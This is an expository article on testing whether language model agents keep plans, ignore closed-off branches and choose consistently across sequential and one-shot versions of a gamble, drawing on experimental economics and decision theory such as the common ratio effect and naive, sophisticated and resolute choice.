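# Testing whether language model agents keep plans, ignore closed-off branches, and choose alike in sequential and one-shot versions of a decision

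## Decision trees, plans and one choice in five versions

An agent that decides in stages is dynamically consistent if its choices fit together, which involves three separate requirements. *Plan-keeping* means that the agent later does what it chose or planned beforehand, unless it has learned something it had not allowed for. *Branch independence* means that its choice depends only on what can still happen, not on how it got there or on possibilities that have since closed. *One-shot equivalence* means that it chooses the same way when it faces the whole staged problem as a single choice with the same final chances and outcomes. Experimental economists have tested people on these requirements since at least the 1990s. Their designs also suit language model agents, programs in which a language model picks an action, such as a web search, receives the result and picks again.

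Suppose an agent has to answer a question with the help of a search tool. Before starting, it writes a plan to stop and answer from memory if five searches in a row turn up nothing useful. That happens, but the agent runs a sixth search instead of answering.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced similar behaviour in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave agents questions that take two facts to answer, a budget of eight actions, and a search tool that the researchers could break by swapping its results for paragraphs from unrelated questions. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the agent whether each result was useful. The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time, yet most of them kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It chose to stop and answer on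 only one of them, but when the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114. Adding a rule to the prompt to stop after five useless results in a row helped only partly, and with some models not at all. Because the researchers set that rule, an agent that ignored it had not necessarily abandoned a plan of its own. Agents also keep searching when the tool works. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that useful evidence often turned up early, but their six agents tended to keep searching for little return.

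Several different faults could explain the sixth search. The agent may have abandoned its plan, searching again even though it had chosen to stop at this point and nothing unforeseen has happened. Or the five failed searches may be influencing it, in which case a fresh copy of the agent with the same question, the same three actions left and the same knowledge that the tool is broken would stop at once. The agent's preference may also depend on how the problem is presented. If it were offered two complete policies side by side, with the overall chance of a right answer and the cost of each, it would pick the one that stops after five failures, but it continues when it meets the same problem one step at a time.

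The fixes also differ. Reminding an agent of its plan might help if it has lost track of the plan, but would do little if it is reacting to its own wasted effort. In that case, clearing some of that effort from its history might work better.

Search is a poor setting for telling these faults apart, because nobody knows the exact chance that a sixth query will succeed. An agent that changes course may have had good reason to revise its estimate of that chance. Economists avoid this problem by using small gambles with known probabilities.

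### Trees, plans and lotteries

A decision tree lays out a staged problem from its start to every possible end. The trees in *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) have the usual three parts. At choice points, the agent picks an option. At chance points, a random event with known probabilities determines what comes next. Final outcomes are what the agent ends up with. For the search agent, "search again or answer" is a choice point, and whatever the tool returns is a chance point. Once a chance event has happened, the branches for its other possible results are closed off.

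A plan names an option for every choice point the agent might reach. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. Carrying out a plan is in effect playing a lottery. Suppose an agent survives an opening risk with probability 0.25 and can then take either £8 for sure or a gamble that pays £14 with probability 0.8. If it plans to gamble, it has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance of getting £14. If it plans to take the sure money, it has a 0.25 chance of getting £8. Either plan otherwise leaves it with nothing. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, call two trees strategically equivalent when the plans available in them yield the same set of lotteries. The trees may still differ in when the agent chooses and when the uncertainty is resolved.

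Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of how to rank lotteries. It values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The utilities are derived from the agent's own preferences, by a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and, later, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning £14 has a utility of 1, the utility of £8 is the chance of winning £14, and otherwise nothing, that the agent finds exactly as good as £8 for sure. An agent for whom that chance is 0.7 should prefer a 0.8 chance of £14 to a sure £8. For a more cautious agent it might be 0.9, and that agent should take the £8. Both satisfy the theory, which requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other but doesn't set how much risk the agent should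 accept.

Decision theory began as an account of single choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists disagree about whether a tree and a one-shot list of options depict the same decision problem. An agent that fails one-shot equivalence is therefore not irrational by everyone's standard. But nobody can infer its behaviour in a staged task from its answers to a questionnaire.

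### A language model as a test subject

Language models normally sample their answers. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the software draws one of them, so the same prompt can lead to different choices. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), all four models tested behaved differently across repeated attempts at identical tasks, and even the most consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 2.3 distinct sequences of actions. People vary too, but a model's variation is easier to measure. A test should compare how often the model takes the gamble in each version of a problem over many runs, each a fresh session with no memory of the others, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

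A model also works only from what it learned in training and its context, which is the text that the surrounding software sends with each request. Anthropic's programming interface, for example, is stateless by default, so a developer's program has to resend the whole conversation every time. In some ways this makes a model easier to test than a person. Cubitt and colleagues gave each student only one choice for real money, because a second would have turned the experiment into a bigger decision tree than the one they wanted to study. Researchers can give a model each version of a problem in a separate context, with no trace of the others.

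An experimenter can also invent a model's past, since Anthropic lets developers write the assistant's earlier turns in a conversation. The experimenter can then give the model a history in which it survived a risk, or a plan that it never made. This is convenient, but it leaves some doubt about whether the test concerns the model's own plan or a text that resembles one.

In long tasks, the software also edits the model's input. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a feature that replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *Context editing* describes one that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, whether earlier reasoning stays in context depends on the model. Evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can trim conversations in similar ways, clearing old reasoning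 before tool results.

These details affect what a test can show. An agent may form a plan in its reasoning, lose that reasoning when the software discards it, and then act differently ten steps later. Forgetting the plan is a real failing in an agent, but it is different from changing its mind. An agent can also look better than it is, if it seems indifferent to wasted effort only because the software has deleted its failed searches.

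### The five versions

The running example uses the amounts and probabilities in the small tree above, which come from the experiment by Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer. That experiment gave students the first two of the versions below. In every version, the choice is essentially between a safe £8 and a riskier £14.

| Version | What the agent faces | What the step from the version above tests |
|---|---|---|
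| 1. Plain choice | £8 for sure, or £14 with probability 0.8 | (starting point) |
| 2. After the risk | The agent has just survived a risk that would have left it with nothing, with probability 0.75. It now chooses between £8 for sure and £14 with probability 0.8 | Branch independence |
| 3. Before the risk | The same risk still lies ahead. The agent settles now which of the two options it will have if it survives | Plan-keeping |
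| 4. Two-stage lotteries | One choice between two described lotteries. Each goes on to a second stage with probability 0.25; there, one pays £8 for sure and the other pays £14 with probability 0.8 | One-shot equivalence (one choice in place of a staged problem) |
| 5. One-stage lotteries | £8 with probability 0.25, or £14 with probability 0.2 | One-shot equivalence (reduction) |

Versions 1 and 2 are identical from the choice point onwards. They differ only in that version 2 has an earlier branch, now closed off, in which the agent would have received nothing. If the agent gambles more often in one version than in the other, it is being influenced either by that outcome, which can no longer happen, or by the experience of having avoided it. An agent that ignores closed-off branches satisfies branch independence, which economists call separability or consequentialism.

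Versions 2 and 3 have the same tree but differ in when the agent chooses. The agent learns nothing from surviving that it had not already allowed for, because its choice in version 3 takes effect only if it survives. Under the principle economists call timing independence, an agent should make the same choice whether it chooses before or after the chance event. An agent that picks the gamble in version 3 but the sure £8 in version 2 would drop its plan if left free to act after that event.

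Version 4 removes the later choice point, so the agent picks one of two staged lotteries and makes no further decision if it survives. Version 5 then multiplies the probabilities of the stages together. Economists use the term "reduction" for treating a staged lottery as equal to its multiplied-out form. Both steps fall under one-shot equivalence, but they are worth separating because an agent might be indifferent to where its choice sits in the tree and still respond differently to "a quarter, then four fifths" and to "a fifth".

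The four steps in the table follow the four principles of dynamic choice that Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) distinguished in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*. Hey and Paradiso posed their problems in sequential, planned and non-sequential forms, which roughly match versions 2, 3 and 4, but they asked students how much they would pay to play each one, not what they would choose in it. The terminology is less settled than the designs. Many economists use "dynamic consistency" only for plan-keeping, as Nebout and Dubois (2014) do in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, which tests dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction as three separate properties.

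### The common ratio effect

The chances in version 5 are those in version 1 divided by four, so certainty becomes 0.25 and 0.8 becomes 0.2. An agent that chooses the £8 in version 1 and the £14 in version 5 shows the common ratio effect, in which an agent prefers the safer of two prizes when it is certain but switches to the riskier one when both chances shrink by the same factor. The effect is a form of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

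Expected utility theory cannot accommodate choosing both the sure £8 in version 1 and the £14 lottery in version 5. If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of £14 is 1, the first choice implies that the utility of £8 is above 0.8. The second implies that 0.2 is greater than 0.25 times the utility of £8, so that utility must be below 0.8.

The common ratio effect can be large for sums close to these. When Cubitt and colleagues asked their students to imagine choosing between £18 for sure and £30 with probability 0.75, 54% took the gamble. When both probabilities were divided by five, 88% chose the £30 option. Across the wider literature, the share of studies that show the effect depends on how strict the test is. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a survey in which 78% of 143 studies are consistent with the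 effect. The paper's stricter criterion requires the more frequent choice to switch from the safe option to the risky one. By that criterion, 41% of the studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse.

The stricter criterion matters for a subject that samples its answers, because noise alone can produce what looks like the effect. An agent might follow expected utility except for random slips, and take the £8 in 80% of runs of version 1. In version 5 the difference in expected utility between its options is only a quarter as large, while the slips are as big as before. Under the logit rule, a standard formula for noisy choice, it will take the £8 lottery in about 59% of runs. Comparing the two rates would suggest a common ratio effect of 21 percentage points, although the agent's underlying preference never changed. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that the rates should match if the noise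 is instead in the utilities themselves, so that the agent's caution varies slightly from run to run. Nobody has settled which kind of noise a given model has, so a flip in the majority choice is much safer evidence than a shift in the rate.

This problem can also arise between versions 2 and 3, not only between the two ends of the chain. In version 2 the agent weighs only what is left, but in version 3 it may well weigh the overall lotteries, with their small probabilities. Its choice rates could then move towards one half between those two versions, which would look like a failure to keep plans.

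If the majority choice differs between versions 1 and 5, it must flip at some step in between. This is the starting point for a proof that no such agent can meet all the requirements at once. The step where the choice flips shows which requirement the agent fails. An agent that mostly takes the £8 in versions 1 and 2 but mostly gambles from version 3 onwards has trouble keeping plans. One that mostly takes the £8 until version 5 has trouble only with reduction, not with plans or closed-off branches. Matching choices in versions 1 and 5 are weaker evidence of consistency than they look, because the choice could flip and then flip back in between, and an experimenter who ran only those two versions would miss both flips.

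## Why an agent that breaks expected utility must fail at least one test

Suppose an agent takes the sure £8 in version 1, the plain choice, and meets every requirement in the chain. Suppose also that its choices contain no noise, so it always chooses the same way in the same version. We can then deduce its other four choices one at a time.

1. Version 2 offers the same two options after a survived risk, so branch independence requires the £8.
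2. In version 3 it settles the same choice before the risk, so timing independence requires the £8 again.
3. Version 4 presents the options of version 3 as two-stage lotteries. If it doesn't matter to the agent whether it is picking an option or a lottery, it picks the lottery that ends in £8.
4. In version 5 it sees only the overall chances. An agent that accepts reduction picks £8 with probability 0.25.

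So the agent must prefer a 0.25 chance of £8 to a 0.2 chance of £14. An agent that shows the common ratio effect prefers the £14 lottery instead, and must therefore break at least one of the four links.

Together, these steps imply a case of expected utility's *independence axiom*, although none of them refers to expected utility. According to the axiom, if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with Q otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with Q otherwise. In the running example, A is £8, B is the gamble on £14, the probability is 0.25 and Q is nothing. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, states the general result. If an agent has complete, transitive and continuous preferences, reduces staged lotteries and ignores closed-off branches, then it keeps its plans in every tree if and only if it satisfies the independence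 axiom.

The closed-off branch can be worth something. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, describes an example that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An agent that draws a white ball chooses between $1 million for sure and $5 million with probability 10/11. An orange ball pays $1 million in one game and nothing in the other. Before the draw, people with the preferences in Allais's original paradox want a white ball to bring the sure million if orange pays $1 million, and the gamble if orange pays nothing. But once a white ball is drawn, both games offer the same choice. An agent with these preferences that ignores the orange prize at that point will choose the same option in both games, and so go against its earlier preference in one of them.

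The proof doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences fit expected utility. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reexamined 143 experimental designs and found that the effect depends systematically on how the experimenters set up the choice. Payoff amounts that produce the effect in students may not produce it in a given language model.

### Naive, sophisticated, resolute and non-reducing agents

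The usual names for the agents in this debate come from problems that don't involve chance. In one, by the economist Peter Hammond, a person is considering trying an addictive drug. Their first choice is to take it for a while and then stop, their second is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But anyone who starts will later prefer to continue.

A *naive* agent (Lotito's term is "myopic") adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will later want to follow through. It starts taking the drug, intending to stop, but becomes addicted. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its change of mind, rules out any plan it would not follow, and picks the best of what remains, so it never starts. A *resolute* agent starts and then stops as planned, even though by then it would rather continue.

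With gambles, the agent changes its mind because of its attitude to risk, not because of addiction. An agent that shows the common ratio effect prefers the £14 option when it considers the overall chances at the start, but prefers the £8 once the earlier risk has passed. The naive, sophisticated and resolute agents deal with that conflict in different ways.

A fourth agent avoids the conflict because it doesn't reduce staged lotteries to single-stage ones. It replaces each second stage with the sum of money it finds equally good, then values the first stage with those sums in place. This procedure satisfies compound independence (Segal 1990, *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*).

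An agent's choice in version 4 can depend on how it handles the two stages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent values a chance of a prize by multiplying the prize by a weight, and its weights are 0.55 for a probability of 0.8, 0.30 for 0.25 and 0.26 for 0.2. In version 1 it picks the sure £8 over the gamble, which is worth 0.55 × 14 = 7.70. In version 5 it picks the £14 lottery, worth 0.26 × 14 = 3.64, over the £8 lottery, worth 0.30 × 8 = 2.40. This pair of choices is the common ratio effect. In version 4, if the agent multiplies the probabilities first, it gets the same values as in version 5 and picks the £14. If it works backwards, it values the second-stage gamble at 7.70 and the chance of reaching it at 0.30 × 7.70 = 2.31, which is less than 2.40, so it picks the £8.

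The table gives each agent's choice in all five versions, where "£14" means the option with the £14 prize. The last four agents show the common ratio effect.

| Agent | 1. Plain choice | 2. After the risk | 3. Before the risk | 4. Two-stage lotteries | 5. One-stage lotteries | Broken link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, more cautious | £8 | £8 | £8 | £8 | £8 | None |
| Expected utility, less cautious | £14 | £14 | £14 | £14 | £14 | None |
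| Naive | £8 | £8 | £14 | £14 | £14 | Timing independence (2 to 3) |
| Sophisticated | £8 | £8 | £14 | £14 | £14 | Timing independence (2 to 3) |
| Resolute | £8 | £14 | £14 | £14 | £14 | Branch independence (1 to 2) |
| Non-reducing | £8 | £8 | £8 | £8 | £14 | Reduction (4 to 5) |

The resolute agent's choice in version 2 depends on it having known about the choice before the risk, so that it could make a plan. If an experimenter writes into a language model's history that it survived the risk, a resolute model has no plan to keep and may take the £8. None of these agents chooses differently in versions 3 and 4, but a real agent could if describing the options as complete lotteries changed how it saw them.

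### Why a single consistency score is not enough

Counting how many of the four neighbouring pairs of versions get the same choice does not distinguish the naive, sophisticated, resolute and non-reducing agents, because each scores three out of four. Comparing only versions 1 and 5 does not distinguish them either, because all four agents fail. Yet one of these agents drops its plans, another keeps them against its own later preference, and another has no difficulty with plans.

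A score could also fail to show the effect of an attempted fix. Suppose a developer trains the naive agent to carry out its plans but doesn't change its preferences in versions 1 and 5. The agent will now gamble in version 2 as well. It has become resolute and fails branch independence instead of timing independence, but its score is still three out of four. The proof guarantees at least one failure as long as the agent's choices in versions 1 and 5 differ.

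Sampling makes a model's faults even harder to identify. A model might act naively in half of its runs and fail to reduce compound lotteries in the other half. Across many runs, it would never gamble in versions 1 and 2, would gamble half the time in versions 3 and 4, and would always pick the £14 lottery in version 5. An agent that had two milder faults in every run could produce the same rates.

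### Telling a naive agent from a sophisticated one

The naive and sophisticated agents make the same choices in the table because neither has to predict its own later behaviour. Version 3 is binding, so the agent settles in advance what it will get if it survives. In version 2, the risk is over and no later choice remains. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter has to ask about a later choice that is still open.

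Before the agent faces the risk, the experimenter can ask what it will take if it survives and is free to choose. The naive agent predicts the £14 gamble but then takes the £8, while the sophisticated agent correctly predicts that it will take the £8. The question must be about what the agent *will* do, because both would answer "the gamble" if asked what they would like to do.

The other question, also asked before the risk, lets the agent make a binding commitment to the £14 gamble for a fee, which comes out of the £14 if it wins. With the invented weights above, a sophisticated agent expects to end up with the £8 plan, worth 2.40. It should therefore accept any fee below about £4.77, the point at which the locked-in gamble is also worth 2.40 (0.26 × 9.23). A naive agent sees no reason to pay, because it expects to choose the gamble anyway.

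Neither answer is enough by itself to identify the type of agent. Like the naive agent, a resolute agent refuses to pay, but it has a better reason because, as Etchart-Vincent points out, it can carry out its plan for free. It differs from the naive agent by taking the gamble in version 2. The non-reducing agent, like the sophisticated one, predicts that it will take the £8, but it wants the £8 from the start and would not pay to be tied to the gamble.

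An agent offered a commitment is in effect choosing between two decision trees, one with a later choice point and one without. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, proved that an agent's preferences over whole decision trees are enough to characterise sophisticated planning. An experimenter who doubts a model's descriptions of itself can therefore use the model's choice of tree instead.

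The philosopher Edward McClennen used a decision tree that separates naive, sophisticated and resolute agents by their choices alone. Lotito presents it with prizes from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The agent first chooses between a lottery that pays $2,401 with probability 0.34 and $1 otherwise, and a risk that it survives with probability 0.34. If it survives, it can take $2,400 for sure or $2,500 with probability 33/34. This agent would take the sure $2,400 if offered only those last two options, but when it compares whole plans by their overall chances, it likes the plan to gamble best.

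The naive agent stays in, intending to gamble, and takes the $2,400 if it survives. Whatever happens, it ends up a dollar worse off than if it had left. The sophisticated agent foresees this and leaves. The resolute agent stays in and gambles. The sophisticated agent saves the dollar but gives up the lottery it wanted most, which is part of McClennen's case for being resolute.

### Which principle to give up

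The theorists agree on the proof but disagree about how a rational agent should respond to it. Hammond accepted all the principles in 1988 and used them to defend expected utility. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) includes a summary of his argument, written by the AI model Claude Opus 5, which Hammond called very good. The argument has three main premises. The first is that if two decision trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both. The second is that what an agent does at a choice point must not depend on how it got there. The third is that the agent's decision rule must cover every possible finite tree. An agent that meets these premises has a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the independence axiom. If it also meets a continuity premise, it maximises expected utility.

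Hammond's argument needs only two steps in the running example. If the agent ignores how it reached a choice, then choosing the £8 in version 1 means choosing it in version 2. Versions 2 and 5 have the same overall chances and prizes, so the other premise directly implies that the agent also chooses the £8 option in version 5.

In Hammond's framework, anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and sunk costs, has to count as part of the decision's consequences. This protects the theory from many apparent counterexamples but can make it untestable. If "£8 after a narrow escape" is a different outcome from "£8", an agent that chooses differently in versions 1 and 2 has broken no principle. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance what counts as an outcome, and in the five versions here, only money counts. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*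 (2022), Hammond revises the 1988 argument and regards the result as an advance.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up branch independence, arguing that a risk the agent has already borne can still matter to it. Machina's agent still prefers the gamble after surviving the risk, so it needs no willpower to take it. McClennen gives up the same principle in the 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, but his agent gambles because it has resolved to, and would take the £8 if it faced the choice afresh.

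In the book's chapter *Connections*, McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds, as a workable answer for agents whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility. Etchart-Vincent explains the reasoning by treating an agent as a series of selves, one at each choice point, which can all gain by cooperating. The argument is weakest for the self that has to keep the bargain. In a single run of version 2, the agent that has survived the risk would rather have the £8, and any benefit from being the kind of agent that gambles must come from some other occasion.

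Segal drops reduction instead. Together with continuity, reduction and compound independence imply expected utility, but Segal shows that either axiom alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. An agent can therefore show the common ratio effect and still satisfy compound independence. Segal thought compound independence fitted the evidence on people better than reduction did. Mongin (2019) explains in *The Allais paradox* that decision theorists were slow to separate the two axioms because most early axiom systems described a lottery as a list of probabilities for final outcomes. Under that description, a two-stage lottery and its multiplied-out form are the same object, so an agent can't prefer one to the other. Etchart-Vincent thinks the practical difficulty of calculating probabilities in trees without reduction may explain why few theorists have pursued Segal's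 approach.

Failing a test is therefore not always a defect. The naive agent is the hardest to defend, since it can end up worse off whatever happens, and Etchart-Vincent notes that critics of expected utility use it mainly for contrast. Etchart-Vincent considers the sophisticated agent little better, because it too can settle for an inferior lottery, but doubts that people find it easy to be resolute and stick to a plan. Gambling in version 2 is a mistake by Hammond's standards but may be good practice by McClennen's, so a developer who wants an agent to stick to its plans might accept it.

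### Rival meanings of "consistency" and "consequentialism"

These authors often use the same words for different requirements. Machina uses "consequentialism" to mean ignoring closed-off branches, while Hammond uses it to mean that the shape of the tree makes no difference. In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), another chapter of the same book, McClennen separates Hammond's requirement into reduction and choosing alike whether the agent acts in stages or settles everything at the start. Hammond uses "consistency" to mean ignoring how the agent reached a choice point. A naive agent meets that condition at every choice point, even though it is the standard example of dynamic inconsistency.

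| Term | Used by | What it requires | Versions that test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Machina, Etchart-Vincent, *When Allais meets Ulysses* | Branch independence | 1 and 2 |
| Separability | McClennen, Cubitt and colleagues | Branch independence | 1 and 2 |
| Consistency | Hammond | Branch independence | 1 and 2 |
| Consequentialism | Hammond | The same consequences from any two trees that make the same ones achievable | 2 and 5 |
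| Dynamic consistency | McClennen, Lotito | Carrying out the plan the agent adopted | 2, after asking for a plan |
| Dynamic consistency | Etchart-Vincent | The same choice in stages as when settled in advance | 2 and 3 |
| Timing independence | Cubitt and colleagues, Hey and Paradiso | The same choice, or the same value placed on the problem, before and after a chance event | 2 and 3 |
| Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence | McClennen | The same choice in stages as in one choice at the start | 2 and 3 |
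| Compound independence | Segal | The same preference between two lotteries when each becomes a second stage | 1 and 4 |
| Reduction | Most authors | Treating a staged lottery as equal to its multiplied-out form | 4 and 5 |

Lotito classes the sophisticated agent as dynamically consistent and Etchart-Vincent classes it as dynamically inconsistent, although they describe the same behaviour, because they define consistency differently. Lotito, following McClennen, compares the agent's later choice with the plan it adopted, and a sophisticated agent adopts only plans it will follow. Etchart-Vincent compares what the agent does in stages with what it picks when it can settle everything in advance, and a sophisticated agent's choices differ between the two. Comparing versions 2 and 3 uses Etchart-Vincent's definition, so it flags a sophisticated agent as well as a naive one, even though the sophisticated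 agent has never abandoned a plan. An experimenter can tell the two agents apart with a forecast, an offer of commitment or McClennen's tree.

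## Keeping a plan: what it requires and what people do

To show that an agent broke a plan, an experimenter has to know that it had one. In the running example, the plan is which option to take after surviving the risk.

If an agent learns something its plan did not allow for, it can depart from the plan without breaking it. Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000), in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, therefore require the probabilities in a test of plan-keeping to stay fixed. Given the events the plan assumes, the probabilities of the remaining events must be the same when the agent acts as when it planned.

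### Four things that look like plan-breaking

The first is a response to unforeseen news. Busemeyer and colleagues imagine a participant who plans to take a gamble that she believes she has a 0.5 chance of winning. When she reaches the gamble, a reliable source tells her that the chance is below 0.25. If she then declines, her plan no longer applies because she has learned something it did not account for. The search agent in the opening example received no such news, because its plan already allowed for five useless searches.

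An agent may also forget its plan and choose afresh. Showing it the plan again at the choice point can test for this, but the reminder can itself make the agent more consistent. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked students the same question twice, four weeks apart, and did not show them their earlier answers the second time. Seeing those answers might have led some students to repeat them to avoid looking inconsistent.

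Sometimes the agent fails to carry out a plan it hasn't abandoned. The planned option may have disappeared, the budget may have run out, or the agent's command may have contained an error. An experimenter can rule this out by checking that the option was available and recording what the agent attempted.

Finally, the plan may be somebody else's, like the stopping rule that Zhang and colleagues put in their prompts. An agent that follows such a rule may only be obeying, and one that ignores it has only disobeyed, so neither result is much evidence of whether it keeps its own plans. A plan is the agent's own only if the agent chose it when it was free to choose something else.

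### Plans, forecasts and commitments

Before the agent faces the risk in the running example, an experimenter can ask what it intends to take if it survives (a non-binding plan), what it expects to take (a forecast), or what the experimenter should give it (a binding commitment). These answers can differ. The sophisticated agent would commit to the £14 gamble, but it plans and expects to take the £8.

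A non-binding plan is the natural benchmark for later behaviour, but it is hard to elicit well. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, point out that people have no incentive to report their plans honestly unless the experimenter enforces them, and enforcement turns the plan into a commitment. Asking for a plan may also suggest to people that they ought to have one. An experimenter could instead pay for accurate forecasts of later choices, but an agent can then earn the payment by making its forecast come true.

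One compromise is to ask for a choice both before and after the risk and let a coin toss decide which one counts. Both answers then matter, but a person might treat them as parts of one larger gamble and hedge by matching them to reduce the uncertainty. Halevy used a coin toss in one experiment. In another, students didn't know that they would choose again, and only their later choices counted. 48% gave the same answer both times with the coin toss and 42% without it, so hedging probably explains little of the consistency.

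### Is breaking a plan a fault?

The standard argument that abandoning a plan is a fault concerns an agent whose reversals are predictable. Suppose a naive agent that shows the common ratio effect holds a ticket that pays £8 if the agent survives an initial risk of getting nothing. Before the risk, it prefers the gamble on £14, so it pays a trader a penny to swap. If it survives, it prefers the sure £8 and pays another penny to swap back, so it has spent twopence to end up with its original ticket. If it doesn't survive, it gets nothing and has lost a penny. The trader profits either way and can repeat this with the next ticket.

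This argument applies to reversals the agent doesn't foresee. A sophisticated agent refuses the first swap because it can predict the second, and a resolute agent refuses the second swap. An agent that changes its mind at random is also harder to exploit, because the trader doesn't know which swap to offer.

Breaking a plan can cause a loss even when no trader exploits it. In an example from Busemeyer and colleagues, a woman has a prenatal test, planning to end the pregnancy if the result is positive. After the test, she decides to continue the pregnancy whatever the result. The cost of the test is wasted because the result no longer affects her decision.

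Yet Busemeyer and colleagues argue nearly the opposite about her case at the end of their paper. Her emotional state may have changed between the plan and the decision, and they see no way to establish which state should guide her. Perhaps she has discovered what the choice is like when it is real, which could even count as new information about her own preferences that her plan had not allowed for. The addict in Hammond's example is harder to defend, because the drug itself produced the later preference.

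Whether the later preference should override the earlier plan therefore depends on how that preference arose. Small gambles with stated odds avoid much of this difficulty, because someone who has got past the risk in version 2 knows no more about £8 or £14 than before.

### One real choice per person

Cubitt and colleagues' 1998 experiment used real money to test the principles behind the five versions. Each participant read a description of one problem and made one choice. Different groups faced the plain choice (version 1), the choice after the risk (version 2) and the choice before it (version 3). The participants were British students studying a range of subjects. Busemeyer and colleagues report that the prizes went up to about $40.

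Limiting people to one choice keeps the session from becoming a larger decision tree, as it would if the experimenter paid for one of several choices at random. With random payment, the experimenter has to assume that people treat each part of the larger tree as if it stood alone, which is close to what the experiment is meant to test (Cubitt and colleagues, 2010). If the experimenter instead pays for every choice, early winnings can affect how much risk people take later.

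Busemeyer and colleagues report that 38% of 50 people took the gamble in the plain choice, compared with 57% of 51 people who chose before the risk. Choices made after the risk differed significantly from those made before it, but not from plain choices. People therefore violated timing independence, but there was no sign that a closed-off branch affected their choices. Naive and sophisticated agents show the same pattern.

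The samples are small, and the 19-point gap between the plain choice and the choice before the risk is only marginally significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 38 points. The 57% figure represents 29 of 51 people, which does not clearly indicate a majority in the wider population. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found no gap between these two versions in 1981, also with a two-stage problem. Busemeyer and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

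Comparing groups also reveals little about how many individuals would choose differently in the two versions. If the same people had faced both and produced these percentages, anywhere from 19% to 95% of them could have changed their choice, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

### Paying to decide later

Hey and Paradiso collected valuations instead of choices. They auctioned nine decision problems, in three sets, to 40 students at the University of York. The problems in each set offered the same final chances and prizes, but differed in whether the student would choose after an opening risk, before it, or between two complete lotteries. A price on the screen rose steadily from zero, and each student pressed a key when it reached the most they would pay. One problem was then picked at random, and its highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and played it for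 real.

| Choice after surviving | Chance of surviving | Mean bid: choose after the risk | Mean bid: choose before the risk | Mean bid: choose between lotteries | Expected payoff from planning to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4, or £12 with probability 0.8 | 0.3 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 | £2.88 |
| £4, or £7 with probability 0.8 | 0.6 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 | £3.36 |
| £4, or £40 with probability 0.2 | 0.3 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 | £2.40 |

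In every set, students bid just over half as much for choosing before the risk as for choosing after it, and the difference was statistically significant each time. Their bids for choosing after the risk did not differ significantly from their bids for choosing between lotteries.

None of the agents in the previous section would bid this way. Most of them have no reason to care when they make the choice, and the sophisticated agent, which values commitment, should bid more to choose before the risk. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may dislike choosing early because they don't know what they will want later or prefer to put decisions off.

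The bids may not be a good measure of value, however. In the third set, students offered about three times the expected payoff to choose after the risk, which would imply an unusually strong taste for gambles with a small chance of winning. The reported tests are also consistent with 20 bids per problem, although 40 students took part. As Hey and Paradiso note, someone can prefer one way of posing a problem and still choose the same option in all of them. Their experiment gives evidence against indifference to timing, but doesn't show anyone breaking a plan.

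### The same person's plan and final choice

Busemeyer and colleagues compared each student's plans with that student's later choices. Across five experiments, 208 students at Purdue and Indiana universities worked through decision trees on a computer. At each early stage, a student could stop and take 4 cents or pay 1 cent to continue, with an 84% chance of reaching the next stage. Someone who always continued had about a 50% chance of reaching the end. In the first four experiments, the final choice was between 50 cents for sure and a gamble with equal chances of winning $1.20 and having to do 10 to 50 sums.

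The students made this last choice in three ways: at the start, as a plan for the computer to carry out; on reaching the end of a tree; or on its own, without the earlier stages. These correspond to versions 3, 2 and 1, except that the students also made choices earlier in the tree. They also faced the same problem in the same form more than once, which showed how often they changed their answers for reasons unrelated to planning.

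The fifth experiment, with Indiana students, addressed another possible explanation: people might change their minds only because the payoff is closer in time when they make the final choice than when they plan it. The researchers held back all payoffs until the session ended. They also increased the amounts of money, so that the safe option was worth $7 to $11 and the gamble gave an even chance of more or less than that.

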